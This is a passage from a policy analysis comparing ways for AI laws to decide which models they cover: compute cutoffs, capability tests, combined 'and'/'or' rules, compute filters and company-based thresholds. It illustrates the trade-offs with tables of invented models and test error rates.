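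Excluding everyone with industry ties would be hard, because there are few experts and people change jobs. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Carnegie disclosed both moves and said both people had done their work on it before leaving their earlier jobs. An agency could require similar disclosure from its advisers and exclude current employees of AI companies from decisions about pass marks.

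Government agencies have interests too. President Trump has told the national security establishment, which includes the NSA, to make the most advanced models widely available to its staff. The framework offers the government early access to covered models, so the NSA might classify more models as covered to get that access. The Great American AI Act draft would have required CAISI to speed up AI adoption as well as measure AI's risks.

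Notice and comment can't remove these interests, but it would make their effects easier to see. In the sample test using AISI's range The Last Ones, raising the pass mark from five successes in ten attempts to eight would exempt the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. If an agency made that change after a developer objected, it would have to publish the change and respond to comments. Other companies and the public could challenge its reasons.

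## How would combined tests sort the same models?

An agency that writes a capability standard can also keep the compute threshold. The law then has to join the two tests with "or" or "and", and that choice determines which models it misclassifies.

Suppose a law covers any model that exceeds a compute cutoff or reaches the pass mark on a test of dangerous capabilities. It misses a dangerous model only if the model falls below both thresholds, so it misses fewer dangerous models than either test would alone. It also covers more harmless models, because one mistaken result is enough to include them. If the law instead requires a model to meet both conditions, it covers fewer harmless models, but a mistake on either measure is enough to exclude a dangerous one.

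The table uses invented figures to show the size of the effect. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. The compute cutoff misses 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly covers 40% of the harmless ones. The capability test misses 20% and wrongly covers 10%. The two tests' errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 10 | Harmless models covered, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute only** | 3 | 36 |
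| **Capability only** | 2 | 9 |
| **Compute or capability** | 0.6 | 41.4 |
| **Compute and capability** | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The "or" rule misses so few dangerous models because 20% of 30% is only 6%, but that calculation assumes the two measures' errors are independent. Real errors are probably related. A developer that could afford little training compute may also lack the money to draw out its model's best performance in a test, so both measures would miss the same model. If every dangerous model that the test missed was also below the compute cutoff, the "or" rule would miss two dangerous models, the same number as the test alone.

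Many proposals use both "and" and "or" to join their conditions. Anthropic's framework requires a very large model and either high AI revenue or high research spending. The Great American AI Act draft adds a revenue threshold to the basic category of "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When lawmakers add a condition with "and" to protect small firms, they also exclude dangerous models that don't meet it.

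### Compute first, then capability

Under a filter design, a developer whose training run exceeds the cutoff must notify the government and test the model. Heavier duties, such as stronger security or outside audits, apply only if the tests find a dangerous ability.

Heim and Koessler favour this design. They compare it to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, then does a thorough risk assessment only if it does.

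In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of the group Governor Newsom convened, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also prefer to use compute as a filter, if lawmakers use it at all. They note that developers can measure compute earlier and by more settled methods, but that outsiders may find capability easier to check because they can rerun a test. They also warn that an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which may lead to widespread non-compliance.

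For the heavier duties, a filter is an "and" rule: a model must exceed the cutoff and then do well on the tests. A dangerous model below the cutoff never reaches the tests. The FRONTIER Act has this problem, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, says it sets obligations according to what a system can do.

The simplest remedy is a lower cutoff, which is easier to justify when crossing it leads only to notification and testing. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas suggested starting at 10^24. He counted about ten models from seven organisations that had passed that level. Many more have passed it since, so even light duties would now involve a lot of testing.

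### Compute or capability

The EU comes closest to an "or" design, because the Commission can designate a capable model that used less compute than the cutoff. Sexton notes that California and New York have no explicit equivalent. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the compute threshold should be supplemented with benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

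Combining the two measures is attractive because each makes up for gaps in the other. The compute cutoff applies from the first day of training, before anyone can test the model, and it still applies if the test later underestimates the model's capability. The capability test adds capable models that developers trained with less compute than the cutoff.

However, this design imposes the full duties on every large model, including harmless ones, unless the law allows exemptions. It also leaves small developers unsure whether they need to test. A law could spare them by covering a model below the cutoff only once a regulator designates it, but the regulator may not learn of a dangerous model until its developer has released it.

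Arnold and Bernardo suggest ways to keep such a law from expanding too far. A purpose clause could require future changes to the law to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Open-source developers could be exempt until someone shows that their models materially increase a specific risk and that lighter restrictions wouldn't be enough. This exemption would protect most open models well, but people would be downloading copies of a dangerous one while the regulator was still gathering evidence.

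### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should mainly classify companies. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

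They argue partly that models are hard to define and count. It is unclear whether compute spent on a failed experimental training method should count toward the total, or whether the law should cover a second model trained with less compute using a more efficient design that a covered model invented. Developers also constantly revise and combine their models, so a law has to say when a change produces a new one. Under a company rule, a developer could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and the law would not need to define where one model ends and the next begins.

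They also point out that some dangers don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a risk by combining a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology with a weaker model that does. Similarly, American law regulates banks largely as companies because their products change quickly and a failure elsewhere in the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory usually can't become riskier because of something its maker does.

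The main objection to generic company thresholds is that small companies can build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against them for this reason and gave DeepSeek as the example. They added that Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by measures such as headcount, while the law could cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Arnold and Bernardo likewise preferred to combine compute with other measures, because they think the special problems of these models come from the models and not from who made them.

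Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only spending on advanced AI, so it would exempt a supermarket chain with a few AI projects and include an AI company with few employees. It doesn't address the DeepSeek problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. They would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure more resilient, and they worry that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They think a company rule would still be necessary if this happened, because the most advanced developers would continue to create distinctive risks.

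A company might also try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split spending would be obvious. Their reply seems right for the largest developers.

Lawmakers would have to choose a spending test, a revenue test or both. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that cutoffs based on compute or training cost won't reliably exempt start-ups and that revenue would work better. A revenue test would exempt start-ups more reliably, but like California's, it would also be lenient toward a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet. A spending test would cover that company, which could afford to comply.

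### Five models under six rules

The five models below are invented, though some resemble real ones. For now, we assume that the test results are always right, so a model is dangerous if and only if it reaches a pass mark.

| Illustrative model | Training compute | Developer's yearly revenue | Developer's yearly AI research spending | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old giant**, now well behind the frontier | 3 × 10^26 | $200 million | $400 million | Reaches no pass mark |
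| **Flagship**, among the best available | 2 × 10^27 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Reaches the cyber and biology marks |
| **Open cyber model**, cheap and open-weight | 8 × 10^24 | $100 million | $300 million | Reaches the cyber mark |
| **Distilled model**, a small copy by the flagship's developer | 5 × 10^23 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Reaches the biology mark |
| **Biology model**, trained on proteins and DNA | 3 × 10^23 | $10 million | $40 million | Reaches the biology mark, by helping experts |

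Each rule decides which models carry a full set of safety duties. The filter also imposes light duties of notification and testing on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company rule covers all models from any developer with more than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. All six rules can apply to specialised models as well as general-purpose ones, which makes them broader than most real laws.

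| Rule | Old giant | Flagship | Open cyber model | Distilled model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10^26 cutoff** | Over-inclusive | Correct | Under-inclusive | Under-inclusive | Under-inclusive |
| **10^26 cutoff and $500 million revenue** | Correct | Correct | Under-inclusive | Under-inclusive | Under-inclusive |
| **Capability test only** | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
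| **Compute filter, then capability** | Over-inclusive, but light duties only | Correct | Under-inclusive | Under-inclusive | Under-inclusive |
| **Compute or capability** | Over-inclusive | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Company rule** | Correct | Correct | Under-inclusive | Correct | Under-inclusive |

The capability test gets a perfect row only because the example assumes the test makes no errors. The selection of models also favours rules that cover many models, since four of the five are dangerous and most real models are not. If the set also had 300 small, harmless models and the test wrongly flagged 5% of them, the capability-only rule and the "or" rule would each cover 15 more harmless models. The filter would cover none of the 300 because it would never test them.

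All six rules classify the flagship the same way. They classify the old giant differently because it is large but no longer dangerous. The plain cutoff and the "or" rule impose the full duties on it because of its size alone. Under the filter, its developer pays for a round of tests and then has little more to do.

The revenue test and the company rule both exempt the old giant only because its developer is small. Both would cover the same model if a company with $2 billion in revenue had trained it. They would also exempt the small developer's next model, even if it was dangerous, as long as it used the same compute.

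The open cyber model is covered only by rules that treat a test result as sufficient, because its compute is below the cutoff and its developer is too small for the company rule. Lowering the revenue limit to $90 million would cover the developer, but also many companies whose models are harmless. A filter set at Bas's 10^24 would do better, because the developer would have to test the model and would then owe the full duties.

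The company rule works best on the distilled model, which it covers because the developer is one of the largest in the industry, even though the model took very little compute. Real companies do release small models that are very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and they doubt that OpenAI's "mini" models passed 10^26 operations. If a start-up had distilled the flagship instead, the company rule would not have covered the resulting model.

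Different accounting could also bring the distilled model above the cutoff. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the compute of teacher models that developers use for distillation. If the flagship's 2 × 10^27 operations counted, the three rules that now miss the distilled model would all cover it. But the paper would exclude open resources, so the total for a model distilled from an open-weight flagship might still be very small.

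The biology model is the easiest to miss. A capability rule would cover it only if the tests measure help for experts, since a model that can't hold a conversation would score poorly on a test of advice to novices. A separate cutoff of 10^23 operations for biological models, like the one in the 2023 executive order, would cover it before training. Bas suggests that developers of specialised systems report the type and size of their datasets, including biological sequences, and carry out safety tests above a set amount of data. This requirement could also apply early, though he admits that developers may be reluctant to share their data and that inspecting a large dataset may not be feasible.

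### If the test misses one dangerous model in five

Suppose the test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and everything else stays the same. The table shows how many of the four dangerous models would, on average, escape the full duties.

| Rule | Missed with a perfect test | Missed with the weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| **10^26 cutoff, with or without the revenue test** | 3 | 3 |
| **Capability test only** | 0 | 0.8 |
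| **Compute filter, then capability** | 3 | 3.2 |
| **Compute or capability** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Company rule** | 2 | 2 |

Test errors affect the capability-only rule most, because it relies on the test to catch all four dangerous models. If the errors are independent, the rule has a 59% chance of missing at least one. If they share a cause, such as poor software around the models, it could miss all four together one time in five. Even so, this rule misses fewer dangerous models on average than the company rule unless the test misses at least half of them.

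The "or" rule loses a little less because the flagship stays covered whatever its score. That matters more than the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 suggests, since the flagship probably has far more users than the others. The filter loses little on average only because it had already missed three of the four models. If the test fails on the flagship, the regulator would at least know from the filter that the model exists and could ask for another test, whereas the capability-only rule would place no obligations on the flagship's developer.

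These results assume that somebody tests every model, but a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to, as Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn. If nobody tested the open cyber model or the biology model, the capability-only rule would miss an average of 2.4 dangerous models and the "or" rule 2.2, while the company rule would still miss two. If CAISI tested both models with the same one-in-five error rate, the first two averages would fall back to 0.8 and 0.6.
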